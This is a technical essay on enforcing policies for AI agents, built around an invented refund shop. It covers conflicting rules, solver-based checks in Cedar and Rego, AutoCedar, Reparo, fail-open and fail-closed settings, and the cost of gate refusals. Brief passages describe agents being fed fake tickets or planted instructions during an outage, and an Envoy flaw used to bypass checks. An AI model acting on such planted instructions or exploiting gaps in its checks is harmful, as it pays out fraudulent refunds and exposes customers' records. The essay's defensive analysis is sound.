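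Similarly, a minimal conflict among the shop's rules can contain at most three rules, because there are only three outcomes. If the shop drops any one rule from such a conflict, some outcome satisfies all the others, so it must break only the dropped rule. Each rule therefore has a different outcome that breaks it alone, and there can't be more rules than outcomes. If the shop could also pay the refund as a voucher, in instalments or to another account, there would be more outcomes, and a minimal conflict could contain four or more rules.

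Only the customer-service rule requires the shop to act. Permissions and prohibitions alone cannot contradict each other in this way, because refusing a request never breaks a prohibition. Joshi and colleagues note that Cedar and Rego, another policy language, have no built-in way to express a duty. The one-day promise is therefore probably missing from the gateway's policy, and a program that analysed only that policy would find no contradiction.

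The gateway would refuse the €30 refund because nobody had approved it. If the approval system followed the operations rule, it would not accept a request for such a small amount. The gateway would log an ordinary denial, and the shop would have broken its promise to the customer by the next day. Testing the rules with an €80 refund would not reveal the fault, because the operations rule covers only refunds under €50.

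### A conflict that depends on the available services

Two rules can also be compatible on paper and impossible to follow with the services a company has. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a system that chooses among services for an agent's task and removes those that break a policy. The paper describes three policies that a regulated financial firm might write independently:

- Services may process personal data from the EU only in two European cloud regions.
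- Only a service with an "elevated" trust level may process sensitive financial data.
- A person must approve any call that the system expects to cost more than $5.

Suppose a dataset contains both personal data from the EU and sensitive financial data. An elevated-trust service in Europe could process it without breaking any rule. But the firm's only elevated-trust service is in the United States. Let *C* be the services that the firm has registered, *E* those in the permitted European regions and *T* those with elevated trust:

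*C* ∩ *E* ∩ *T* = ∅

No service remains, so the system reports that it cannot fulfil the request. The conflict arises from a fact about the inventory and the two rules that don't concern cost.

The firm could remove the contradiction without editing either rule, by registering an elevated-trust service in Frankfurt. If it later retired that service, the contradiction would return. A reviewer therefore needs the list of services as well as the rules, and has to repeat the check when the list changes. Chernov warns that without this check, the firm discovers the conflict only when a request fails, perhaps in production.

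Chernov's design also requires that adding a policy never brings back a service that existing policies exclude. This is a sensible safety property, but it means each new mandatory policy can only reduce the choice of services or leave it unchanged. A firm that keeps adding such policies becomes more likely to have no services left to choose from.

Chernov names two classes of failure. In "mutual exclusion", no candidate satisfies all the policies at once, as with the dataset. In "implicit ordering dependence", the right result depends on the order in which the system applies the policies.

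In the paper's example of an ordering failure, one policy prefers a stored result when a new request is similar enough to an old one, and another requires fresh computation for regulatory summaries. If the system selects the stored result before it applies the second policy, the outcome may differ from what it would be if the second policy came first. The problem arises when a preference selects one candidate before the system has applied the other policies. Strict exclusions alone do not cause it, because removing services in any order leaves the same ones.

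The €30 refund is a case of mutual exclusion, and the return fee is an ordering dependence. The other three faults in the shop fit neither class, because the system gives a definite answer whatever order the rules are applied in, though that answer may be wrong.

*Brain API* is a preprint by a single author, and the policies are invented for illustration. Chernov tested whether a prototype reached the right decision under individual policies, and the system does not check whether policies contradict one another. The example makes clear how a conflict can stay hidden until a request arrives, but it provides no evidence of how often this happens.

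### Measurements of growth and conflict

No published study appears to measure how quickly enforced agent policies grow in production or how often their rules contradict one another. Companies have good reason to keep such policies private. *CloudFix* (2025) notes that publishing access policies could expose weaknesses, and its researchers had to collect examples from an Amazon support forum, where they found 282 faulty policies in 9,968 posts. They looked for policies that people had posted for correction, so the collection cannot show what share of all policies are faulty.

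The best measurements of rule complexity come from firewalls, which apply lists of rules to network traffic. Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, examined 84 rule sets that companies had in use between 2003 and 2005. The 54 from one manufacturer, Check Point, had a median of 79 rules and a maximum of 617. Wool checked each set for 36 kinds of error and compared the total with a measure of complexity, FC. For Check Point firewalls, FC is the number of rules multiplied by the number of network connections on the firewall, plus the number of machines and groups that the configuration defines. The relationship was roughly:

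errors ≈ 8 log<sub>10</sub>(FC) − 10

A rule set with a complexity of 1,000 would therefore have about 14 kinds of error, and one with a complexity of 10,000 about 22. Wool recommended giving a new part of the network its own small firewall rather than adding more rules to the main one.

The finding supports keeping rule sets small, but it is weaker evidence about contradictions. Wool counted risky permissions, such as letting outsiders reach file-sharing services, and did not look for conflicting rules. Wool also measured each rule set only once, so the study does not show how any set changed as it grew. The companies had bought firewall-auditing software, some perhaps because their rules were already hard to manage.

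*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand, and compared their permissions with what their code needed. It found that 47.7 per cent had more permissions than necessary, and 18.8 per cent could needlessly raise their own level of access. Such excess would result if developers added permissions and never removed them, but the permissions may also have been too broad from the start.

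*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found developer-written instructions for coding agents in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular code repositories. It also cites an earlier study in which the instruction files kept growing because developers rarely deleted old instructions. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises work by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who found that 2,303 of these files changed through frequent small additions.

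These files show how instructions accumulate, but few resemble an enforced policy. According to *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of 2,303 instruction files found security-related content in 14.8 per cent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, about 0.5 per cent, compared with a third of the files that configure automated software builds. The count for agents is approximate because the search relied on text patterns.

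Mason's study comes closest to measuring contradictions in a real agent. It found 21 cases of interference in the system prompt of a February 2026 version of Claude Code. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

| Kind of interference | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | One section tells the agent always to use its to-do list tool, and the instructions for saving code tell it never to |
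| Overlap | 13 | Three sections tell the agent to read a file before editing it, in slightly different words |
| Unclear priority | 2 | General advice to work in parallel sits beside a procedure with a fixed order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | A planning mode restricts the file-editing tools, while a general rule bans using the shell for file operations |

According to Mason, a program could detect 20 of the 21 cases without a language model, by comparing the scope and type of each instruction. The exception is the planning mode, where the two restrictions together leave the agent with no approved way to change a file.

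Mason infers from the text that different teams, or the same team at different times, wrote the conflicting sections, but has no record of who wrote them. Nobody else labelled the cases independently. The conflicting sections are also instructions to a model, which may follow different ones at different times without reporting a problem. A decision point would at least resolve the same conflict the same way each time.

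In an experiment at IBM, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026, *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*) drafted policies for 102 risks, drawing on several existing collections, and gave them to five reviewers and an approver with real authority in the company. After the discussion, 80 remained. The reviewers had merged duplicates, regrouped related policies and fixed some conflicts, but Baracaldo and colleagues do not report how many conflicts were fixed.

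The drop of about a fifth suggests what a company might face when it first puts 12 teams' rules in one place. It is not an estimate for production policies, because the drafts covered what a model may say and the researchers knew from the start that some overlapped. The shop could measure its own policy's growth more directly by counting the rules each team added and removed every quarter in the policy's version history.

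## Finding and resolving contradictions

A reviewer who compares the shop's 300 rules in pairs will miss the conflict over the €30 refund, because it arises only from three rules together. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can check all the rules at once. If such values exist, it returns "satisfiable" and lists them. Otherwise, it returns "unsatisfiable". Policies also contain amounts, names and lists, so analysts use solvers that can handle these too, a method called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT).

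### From rules to a formula

Each condition in a policy becomes part of the formula. For the shop's two original rules, let *a* be the amount in dollars, *m* mean that the order belongs to the customer in the ticket, and *c* mean that a chargeback is open. The policy becomes:

allow(*q*) ⇔ *a* ≤ 200 ∧ *m* ∧ ¬*c*

Suppose the logistics team adds its permission for parcels lost in transit. If *t* means that the parcel is lost, the new policy is:

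allow′(*q*) ⇔ ((*a* ≤ 200 ∧ *m*) ∨ *t*) ∧ ¬*c*

To find out whether the new policy allows anything the old one did not, the shop asks the solver for a request that satisfies allow′(*q*) ∧ ¬allow(*q*). The solver might return a $900 refund on a lost parcel with no chargeback. Such a request is called a counterexample, and the solver can find it without anyone thinking to test lost parcels.

Other questions take the same form:

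| Question | Formula for the solver | Meaning of "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|
| Does policy *A* allow no more than policy *B*? | *A*(*q*) ∧ ¬*B*(*q*) | *B* allows everything that *A* allows |
| Are *A* and *B* equivalent? | *A*(*q*) ≠ *B*(*q*) | Both allow exactly the same requests |
| Can a permission ever take effect? | The permission matches *q*, and no prohibition does | Prohibitions always defeat it |
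| Is a rule redundant? | The policies with and without the rule differ on *q* | Deleting the rule changes nothing today |

The third question finds permissions that no single prohibition cancels but several together do, as with the two bans on gift-card refunds. If the formula allows only cards sold online or in shops, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the sales team's permission never applies. If the company also sells cards by phone and the formula includes that channel, the solver returns a card sold by phone, to which the permission still applies.

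### The €30 refund in the solver

For the European branch, let *v* mean that a claim is valid and *a* be its amount in euros. As before, *p* means that the agent pays within a day and *h* that a person approves the payment. With their conditions included, the three teams' rules are:

- finance: *p* → *h*
- operations: (*p* ∧ *a* < 50) → ¬*h*
- customer service: *v* → *p*

If the shop checks whether all three can be true together, the solver returns "satisfiable" and might give, as an example, a valid €80 claim that the agent pays after a person approves it. This result is correct but misleading, because it shows only that the shop can handle at least one claim.

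The shop has to add the facts of the claim, *v* and *a* = 30. Customer service's rule then requires the payment, finance's rule requires approval, and operations' rule forbids approval because the amount is below €50, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

A program can find which rules cause the conflict by removing one at a time and checking whether the rest can be satisfied together. In this example, removing any one of the three rules makes the other two satisfiable, so the conflict depends on all three. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of deletion to locate contradictions in the requirements for an access policy.

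This still assumes that somebody thought of a €30 claim. The shop can instead ask for any claim on which every combination of *p* and *h* breaks a rule. There are only four combinations, so the formula can list them all. The solver might return a valid claim for €49, and the algebra gives the full set of impossible claims:

*v* ∧ *a* < 50

The solver could also return a refund of minus €7 unless the formula requires amounts to be positive. The formula therefore has to describe which requests can occur as well as how the rules apply to them.

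### Cedar's analyser and its reach

Vatsa and colleagues trace this approach to older analysers for XACML and to Zelkova, which uses SMT to analyse Amazon's cloud access policies. Amazon's researchers described Zelkova in 2018. *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (2015) had already recommended SMT over decision diagrams and description logic, based on an earlier comparison.

Amazon later designed Cedar so that a solver could analyse it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, the symbolic compiler, that translates policies in three stages. The compiler first turns the types in the schema into types the solver understands, and leaves the request and the stored data as unknowns. It then translates each condition. Finally, it adds constraints that rule out impossible data.

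The last stage was the difficult one. Cedar lets one group belong to another, but two groups cannot each belong to the other. Without a constraint against such loops, the solver could report a problem that depends on one and so could never occur. A constraint covering every possible group would exclude loops, but formulas of that kind are undecidable, meaning that no method is certain to settle them all, and the solver may time out. Cedar's compiler therefore adds constraints only for the groups and other entities that the policy mentions, which are always finite in number.

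Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the resulting analysis is sound, complete and decidable. If it finds no counterexample, none exists. Any counterexample it reports is real, and the solver can in principle always reach an answer. When they published, they were still working on a version of the proof that a computer could check.

In one example, a developer rewrites the rules of a to-do list application, intending only to stop interns from creating lists. The solver finds a case where an intern can no longer see the lists he already owns. It took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to answer each question about the three sample applications. At that speed, checking whether each of 300 rules can take effect would take about 23 seconds, though each question would probably take longer with a larger policy.

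Cedar's analyser would not find the €30 conflict on its own, because Cedar cannot express customer service's duty to pay. The shop could write finance's rule as a ban on payments without approval, and operations' rule as a ban on approved payments under €50. If the shop then asked the analyser whether the permission to pay refunds can ever take effect, the answer would be yes, because an approved €80 refund goes through. To find the conflict, someone would have to know to ask whether the policy allows any refund under €50.

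Rules also need to be checked for errors, because an error can disable a prohibition. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. If an order has no `chargeback_open` field, the fraud team's prohibition causes an error and Cedar ignores it, but the permission still matches, so the refund goes through. Cedar's validator helps prevent this by comparing rules with the schema before release, but the order database must also supply the fields that the schema requires.

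### Why Rego is harder to analyse

Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, builds on Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Its rules can draw on other rules and work through structured input, which makes some policies much easier to write. For example, a Rego policy could add up a customer's refunds this year and refuse the next one if the total exceeds $500, whereas Cedar has no operator for adding up a list.

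The same freedom makes analysis harder. A solver that checks the Rego rule has to reason about lists of every length and may have to follow a decision through many helper rules. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) found that analysis of Datalog-based languages was limited and slower than analysis with SMT. That finding concerns older languages such as ASL, so it is indirect evidence about Rego.

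The shop could keep Cedar and have the gateway calculate the yearly refund total and pass it to the policy as one number. The solver could then analyse the limit easily, but it would take the total as given, so it would not detect an error in the code that adds up the refunds.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

Once the shop has found a conflict, it needs a way to choose between the rules. Suppose the decision point holds a customer service rule that permits valid refunds, and the bans from finance and operations. The table shows what happens to the €30 claim under four schemes.

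| Scheme | Result for the €30 claim | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | The agent cannot pay, with or without approval | The shop breaks its promise, and the log shows an ordinary denial |
| First match, with customer service's rule first | The agent pays without approval | It can also pay €800 without approval |
| First match, with finance first and customer service second | The agent pays after approval | Operations' rule never applies to a valid refund |
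| Numeric priority, with customer service's number highest | The agent pays without approval | Customer service's rule also defeats the fraud team's |
| Priority between two named rules | The agent pays without approval if a narrow permission defeats finance's ban | Somebody has to write the permission and agree the priority |

Deny-overrides is the safest rule for resolving conflicts when the risk is a wrongful payment. Cutler and colleagues value it because it lets a prohibition set a limit that no permission can remove. But it treats every conflict between a permission and a prohibition as if the organisation had already decided in favour of the prohibition.

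Under first match, the order of the list determines which rule applies. Moving customer service's rule to the top to fix a €30 refund also changes the outcome of every larger refund, so a team cannot safely move a rule without reading the rules it passes. Numeric priorities remove the need for a single list but have a similar fault. A team that raises its rule's number to override one rule also overrides every other rule with a lower number, and another team can respond by raising its own.

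Joshi and colleagues argue that ordering rules or giving them priority numbers doesn't record why one should prevail. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses rules about rules, each of which names two rules and gives one priority over the other. In their payments example, one rule bans an agent from making high-value payments by itself, another permits payments the treasury has approved, and a third gives the permission priority over the ban. The company can audit this third rule and control who may change it.

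For the €30 refund, the shop could add a permission to pay valid refunds under €50 without approval, and give it priority over finance's ban. The agent would then pay the €30 refund automatically but still need approval for an €800 refund. This is the best result of the four because it changes only the refunds in dispute.

Joshi and colleagues say that engines such as Cedar cannot express this kind of arrangement. That is true of a named priority, but finance can get the same decisions in Cedar by writing the exception into its own rule:

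```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
unless {
  context.approved ||
  (context.amount < 50 && context.claim_valid)
};
```

If the shop again searches for a claim on which every choice breaks a rule, the solver now returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such claim exists. Editing the ban also requires finance to agree to the exception. A separate priority statement is more useful when the team that owns the ban cannot or will not edit it, for example when a regulator's order overrides a company rule.

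Rules that set priorities among other rules can also contradict one another. If the sales team's rule overrides finance's, finance's overrides the fraud team's and the fraud team's overrides sales', no rule takes priority when a request matches all three. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach lacks a tool for finding conflicts before the policy goes into use. Their policy language can express duties, but in their examples a duty follows from an action that the policy has just permitted. The shop's duty to pay instead begins when the customer makes a claim, so a check that runs only when the agent calls a tool might never create it.

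### Ceilings, owners and release tests

Companies can also prevent many conflicts by limiting the rules each team may write. Millstone describes a design in which the data owner sets the maximum access, and each agent's own policy can only reduce it. Under stated conditions, Millstone proves that the order of the matching rules does not affect the result and that an added restriction never widens access. The proof does not cover new permissions from the data owner, which can raise that maximum.

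A $200 ceiling would have stopped the logistics team's accidental permission for a $900 refund. But a ceiling does nothing for the €30 claim, where the teams' restrictions leave no way to pay. The shop therefore also needs a floor, meaning a set of requests that the policy must keep allowing. Let *F* be the floor, *P* the requests that the policy allows and *U* the ceiling. The shop can release a new policy if:

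*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*

A solver can check both the floor and the ceiling. Teams could then publish their own changes without a central office reading each one, as long as the result stays between the two. In the formal version of this, a team can extend a parent authority's rules but not override them. Joshi and colleagues regard that as an open problem.

The check works only if teams use the same words for the same things, because the solver treats "payments" and "refunds" as unrelated unless the schema connects them. Joshi and colleagues use an ontology, a formal description of which categories belong to which, so a ban on reading health records covers every kind of health record, including kinds added later. Cedar can place actions in groups, although Joshi and colleagues say that a policy author using Cedar has to list each kind separately. The shop could put refunds, vouchers and store credit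 in a group called "payments", and finance could write one rule for the group.

People who don't program also need to be able to read the rules. Baracaldo and colleagues designed a policy format at IBM that lawyers can fill in, and gave it version numbers because auditors needed to trace changes. Their format covers what text a model may produce rather than which tools it may call, but the shop's finance team would also have difficulty reading Cedar's notation.

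Each rule needs a named owner who can agree to an exception. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relaxed an agent's approval requirements in small steps and ended up supervising a powerful system as if it were still a cautious pilot project. If one person owns the approval limit, that person at least has to decide to raise it. AgenticRei's log records which rule matched and a fingerprint of the policy version, which would help the shop trace a refused refund to the rule's owner.

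The shop can turn its solver queries into tests that run before each release. A program would check that no refund exceeds the ceiling, that the agent can still pay a valid €30 claim, and that every permission can take effect. It would also compare the new policy with the current one and show the owner a request on which the two differ. One such request may not reveal every change, so the program should then exclude that kind of request and repeat the comparison.

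Asking whether a rule is redundant helps the shop remove old rules. If the policy allows the same requests with and without a rule, the shop can delete the rule without changing any decision. This evidence is stronger than a log with no recent matches, because it covers requests that nobody has made yet. The same check would have revealed the shop's redundant $100 permission. The owner should still decide whether a redundant rule is a deliberate backup before deleting it.

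### AutoCedar: writing a policy between a floor and a ceiling

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, uses a language model to write Cedar policies from ordinary prose, and a solver to check them. It works in four steps:

1. The model proposes a schema, and a reviewer approves each part.
2. The model turns each requirement into a short Cedar condition. The reviewer sees this in plain English beside the original sentence and approves or rejects it.
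3. Ordinary software combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings, which then stay fixed.
4. The model writes the policy, and Cedar's tools check it. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually gets a counterexample. By default, it has 20 attempts.

The reviewer can be a person or another language model. If two requirements conflict, AutoCedar sends them back for review instead of letting deny-overrides silently resolve the conflict.

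AutoCedar might still miss the €30 conflict. It checks that each floor contains at least one request. If the model treats all valid refunds as one case, an approved €80 refund satisfies the check. If it treats refunds under €50 as a separate case, that case's floor requires a refund to be both "approved" and "not approved". No request can meet both conditions, so the floor is empty and the system reports the contradiction. Whether AutoCedar finds the conflict depends on how the model and the reviewer divide up the requirements.

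On a benchmark of 221 tasks with ready-made schemas and targets, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for every task with each of two models, at an average cost of less than five cents per task. Feedback improved the success rate in an experiment on 100 of these tasks. A single attempt by a model that was shown the target succeeded on 84 tasks, repeated attempts with the tools' ordinary messages succeeded on 94, and repeated attempts with AutoCedar's more specific messages succeeded on all 100.

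Writing the target is harder. In a second test, AutoCedar had to derive the floors and ceilings from prose, and its policies were compared with 200 reference policies. They allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, or 89 per cent. The same model without AutoCedar did so in 132. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish, and the other 19 produced policies that passed every check AutoCedar had set but differed from the reference. In 17 of those 19, the floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference refuses.

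The guarantee therefore depends on the approved target being correct. Vatsa and colleagues also tested the system on prose that a language model wrote from structured specifications, which they acknowledge is clearer than real company documents. They have not yet evaluated the system with people reviewing each requirement, although the design depends heavily on that review.

### Reparo: recovering a policy from an application

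*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches an existing application's code, comments and documentation for evidence of who should have access to what. One language model writes a policy from this evidence without seeing the developers' own policy. The policy language's official validator reports errors, and the model repairs them.

A different model then uses the same evidence to write test requests with expected answers, and Reparo runs the policy on them. Reparo does not use a solver to cover all possible requests. The evaluation covered 228 public code repositories in three languages. The third, OpenFGA, derives access from relationships such as "owner" or "member".

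| Language | Repositories | Developers' rules or models that failed validation | Reparo's valid after repair | Agreement with the test requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 53 | 55.7% | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| OpenFGA | 75 | 40.6% | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Rego | 100 | 52.7% | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

The high failure rates for the developers' policies do not mean that half of these applications made wrong access decisions. In one OpenFGA project, four files failed only because a small configuration file was missing, and the policies passed unchanged once the researchers added it.

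A valid policy can still be wrong, so agreement with the tests matters more than validity. Rego's low agreement may not be due to the language, because decisions in the Cedar and Rego tests depended on many more conditions than those in the OpenFGA tests. Two people reviewed 390 of the tests and judged 91.5 to 96.9 per cent of them correct, depending on the language. When a policy disagreed with a test, Reparo also asked the model to reconsider the test, which may have raised the agreement somewhat. The policy and the tests came from the same evidence, so both could contain the same mistake. For the Cedar policies, the combined tests exercised only 71 to 75 per cent of the rules.

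### Fewer rules or more

In one application, developers had written 11 Cedar statements, all invalid. Reparo produced 10 with one model and 6 with another, mainly by combining similar cases. In a photo-sharing application, it replaced permissions for named individuals with general rules. Across all 53 Cedar repositories, the developers' policies contained 3,890 statements, while Reparo's contained 887 with one model and 862 with the other.

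That is a reduction of more than three-quarters, but some of it comes from missing behaviour. In the 11-statement application, both models missed the same rule because the evidence for it was not in the code or documentation. In the 20 repositories where the researchers could compare complete policies, Reparo's policies gave the same answer as the developers' on 83.9 to 86.5 per cent of requests. A company would need to review the differences before replacing one with the other.

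AutoCedar leaves the company with more to maintain. In Vatsa and colleagues' example, six sentences produce a policy of four rules, plus three floors and two ceilings. The floors and ceilings make later changes safer, because correcting a sentence sends only the conditions that depend on it back for review. But the company also has to keep them up to date, and an outdated ceiling could block a change the company wants.

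Neither study followed a company's policy over time, so neither shows whether such tools slow the growth in rules. Making policies quick and cheap to write could easily speed it up. Reparo takes about five minutes and costs between $0.55 and $1.57 to write and test a policy for one application. A team that can get a new rule so easily has less reason to check whether an existing one already covers the case.

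A company that wants fewer rules could set its current policy as both the floor and the ceiling, and ask a model for a shorter version. The solver would accept the new version only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the current policy. This would safely remove duplicate rules but keep every wrong decision the old ones produce.

### Consistent rules that nobody wanted

A solver compares rules with each other, so it cannot detect a requirement that is missing from all of them or that everybody has misread. For example, it would find no contradiction in a policy that forbids all refunds unless somebody had also written a rule that some refunds must be allowed.

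Vatsa and colleagues give an example in which a musician shares an unreleased album with her band. One possible schema gives each user a role, and the policy lets anyone with the role "band member" download the tracks. Members of every other band on the service could then download them too. Every later check would pass because the mistake is in the schema, which defines the terms the checks use, so only a reviewer who knows what the musician meant could catch it.

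Small differences in wording cause similar problems. In *Say What You Mean*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a smart-home system in which a language model writes access rules and a solver checks them for contradictions and redundancy. They treat a rule that lets children watch television at weekends as equivalent to one that forbids it on weekdays. Under default deny, however, the weekday ban alone would never let the children watch. A solver would detect the difference but could not determine which rule the parents intended.

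Millstone notes that Cedar's analyser can find conflicts, rules without effect and policies that refuse every request. The analyser does not check the parts of Millstone's design that alter requests and filter responses, and it cannot determine whether the data owner chose the right ceiling.

The shop has at least three consistent ways to settle the €30 refund. Finance could allow small payments without approval, operations could let a person approve them, or customer service could drop its one-day promise. All three would pass the solver's check, but the first would expose the shop to fraud, the second would give its staff more work, and the third would make customers wait longer.

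## When the check is unavailable or refuses wrongly

The gateway can be left with a refund request that has been neither allowed nor refused, even when the policy is current and free of contradictions. The decision point may have crashed, lost its network connection or taken too long to respond. Its copy of the policy may be older than the shop permits for refunds. It may also be running normally but return Indeterminate.

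When the check is unavailable, the gateway can fail open and let the refund through, or fail closed and refuse it. It can also fall back to read-only access, which lets the agent look up orders but not change anything until the check is available again.

The right choice depends partly on the cause. An outage usually ends once an engineer fixes it, so the gateway can hold the refund and retry the check. If a faulty rule produces an Indeterminate answer, every retry will produce the same one, so a person should decide the refund. A decision point with an hour-old policy still applies the $200 limit correctly, but it may miss a ban that the fraud team has published since then, so continuing to use the old copy lengthens the exposure window.

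None of these choices would help with the €30 refund in the European branch, because the gateway receives an ordinary denial with nothing to mark it as a fault.

### Settings in Kubernetes and Envoy

Kubernetes lets a company add its own check on each proposed change before it is accepted. The API server sends the details of the change to a webhook, a web address where the company's check runs. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes the `failurePolicy` setting, which controls what happens if that call fails or times out. Envoy, a proxy that relays traffic between services, can check each request with an outside authorisation service. Envoy's *External Authorization* describes the equivalent setting, `failure_mode_allow`.

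| | Kubernetes admission webhooks | Envoy external authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| To fail open | `failurePolicy: Ignore` | `failure_mode_allow: true` |
| To fail closed | `failurePolicy: Fail` (the default) | `failure_mode_allow: false` (the default) |
| Default wait for an answer | 10 seconds, adjustable from 1 to 30 | 200 milliseconds for checks over gRPC, a common protocol between services |
| What the counters separate | Refusals by the policy and refusals due to errors | Denials, errors, and errors that Envoy let through |

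The timeout matters as much as the default. If the shop kept Envoy's 200-millisecond timeout and its decision point took 300 milliseconds to respond under heavy load, every request would count as an error even though nothing had crashed.

Add-ons can also change the default. KEDA, which adjusts how many copies of an application run on Kubernetes, installed its own checks as fail-open in version 2.12, according to KEDA's *admission webhooks*. A company therefore has to look up the setting of each check it runs.

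Failing open is risky because an attacker may be able to cause the fault. GitHub's *GHSA gq3v vvhj 96j6* describes an Envoy flaw that let callers make Envoy send invalid requests to the authorisation service, and so bypass the check wherever it failed open. Kubernetes (2022) similarly reasons that an attacker gains nothing by disabling a check that fails closed. It also warns that failing closed can disrupt the cluster, and suggests that critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open.

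A check that fails closed can block the changes needed to restore it. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* describes an outage at Jetstack, a company that specialised in Kubernetes. An automatic repair recycled the machines running a webhook's servers. The webhook was set to fail closed and covered a broad range of changes, so the API server rejected every write, including those needed to bring the webhook back. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends excluding the webhook's own part of the cluster from its checks. It also warns against having two webhooks check each other, because neither can start if both go down. In the shop, engineers must be able to restart the decision point without its approval.

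Some steps can safely fail open if a later step fails closed. The Kubernetes documentation recommends letting webhooks that modify requests fail open and checking the final result separately. The shop could also let a service that fills in missing refund details fail open, since the refund rules would still apply to the completed call.

The agent also needs to know why a call failed. Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)* gives the same default status code, 403 Forbidden, for a denial and for an error in the authorisation service. An agent that sees only this code might tell a customer she isn't entitled to her refund when the service was down. The shop should configure a different code for errors and tell the agent to promise an answer later.

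If a company does fail open, it should mark the requests it lets through unchecked. Higress, a gateway built on Envoy, can add a header to these requests, according to Higress' *External Authentication*. A backend could read the header and apply its own stricter limit.

### A ten-minute outage

Suppose the shop's decision point goes down for ten minutes on a busy day after Christmas, while the gateway keeps running. (If the gateway crashed too, no refunds could go out under any setting, because only the gateway holds the payments key.) During the outage, the agent proposes 120 refunds, averaging $80 each, and looks up 600 orders. A working check would have allowed 110 of the refunds and all the lookups. The numbers are illustrative.

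| | Fail open | Fail closed | Read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate refunds delayed | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Refunds paid unchecked | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds paid that the policy would have refused | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Order lookups refused | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Order lookups unchecked | 600 | 0 | 600 |

Failing open costs the shop $800 in refunds it should have refused, while failing closed delays 110 customers. If the requests arrive evenly and the gateway queues them until the check is available again, the average wait is about five minutes. The gateway should then evaluate each queued refund with fresh data, because the customer may have opened a chargeback in the meantime.

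Let *q* be the share of refunds that the policy would refuse, *L* the loss from paying one of them, and *d* the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Failing open is cheaper if:

*qL* < (1 − *q*)*d*

With *q* = 10/120 and *L* = $80, failing open is better only if the delay costs the shop more than $7.27 per customer. That seems high for a five-minute wait, so failing closed is better for refunds.

The case for not letting refunds through unchecked is much stronger if someone is trying to exploit the outage. A script that fed the agent fake tickets and triggered two refund calls a second would get 1,200 refunds through in ten minutes. At $80 each, that is $96,000, and the $200 limit would not be enforced either.

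Read-only work is the best of the three options for this shop, but its 600 lookups are unchecked. An agent following a planted instruction could read other customers' records during the outage. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the agent a key that can read only delivery dates, or by having the order database return only the orders of the customer in the ticket.

The gateway could also keep a local rule that permits refunds during an outage, up to $30 each and $500 in total. Some customers would get their money at once, and the shop could lose at most $500 to fake tickets.

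Refusing some actions does more harm than allowing them. One example from Kubernetes is updates that mark failed parts of a cluster as not ready so that traffic goes elsewhere. If a webhook delays these updates, users keep reaching the broken parts for longer. Similarly, if the shop had an agent that froze suspicious accounts, failing closed would leave those accounts open.

### Two tests of what refusals cost

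A working check can also refuse legitimate requests. Kodathala measured this on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. The gateway's main rule allowed payments only to known payees. When there was no attack, both models completed all their tasks without the gateway but only 80 per cent with it, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

If one blocked payment accounts for a fall of 20 percentage points, there were probably only five tasks, so the size of the fall means little. The cause is more informative, because any policy with the same list of known payees would have blocked the same payment. Such a list cannot be used to distinguish a new landlord from a thief. Kodathala concedes that where a model already resists the attack, the gateway only makes the model less useful on these tasks.

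In another test, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that checks raised task success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes customers' bookings. The agent is told to follow a document containing the airline's rules, but the tools carry out any well-formed call, including calls that break the rules. With a cheap model, 78 per cent of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

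Four added programs, called gates, compare a proposed change with the rules and the current database. For example, one gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't permit. If a gate blocks a change, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

In 250 runs, the gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A repetition with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the model completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. The success rate of a stronger model, gpt-5.2, rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

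They also compared each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution. The audit covered five candidate gates, including one on basic-economy tickets that they left out of the final four.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success rate without the gate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be permitted | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 |
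| Baggage must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic-economy rule | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 | +4 |

Of the 320 refusals, 63 were wrong, or about one in five, and 40 of those came from the baggage gate. That gate was wrong 95 per cent of the time, but a company that looked only at the overall gain would have kept it.

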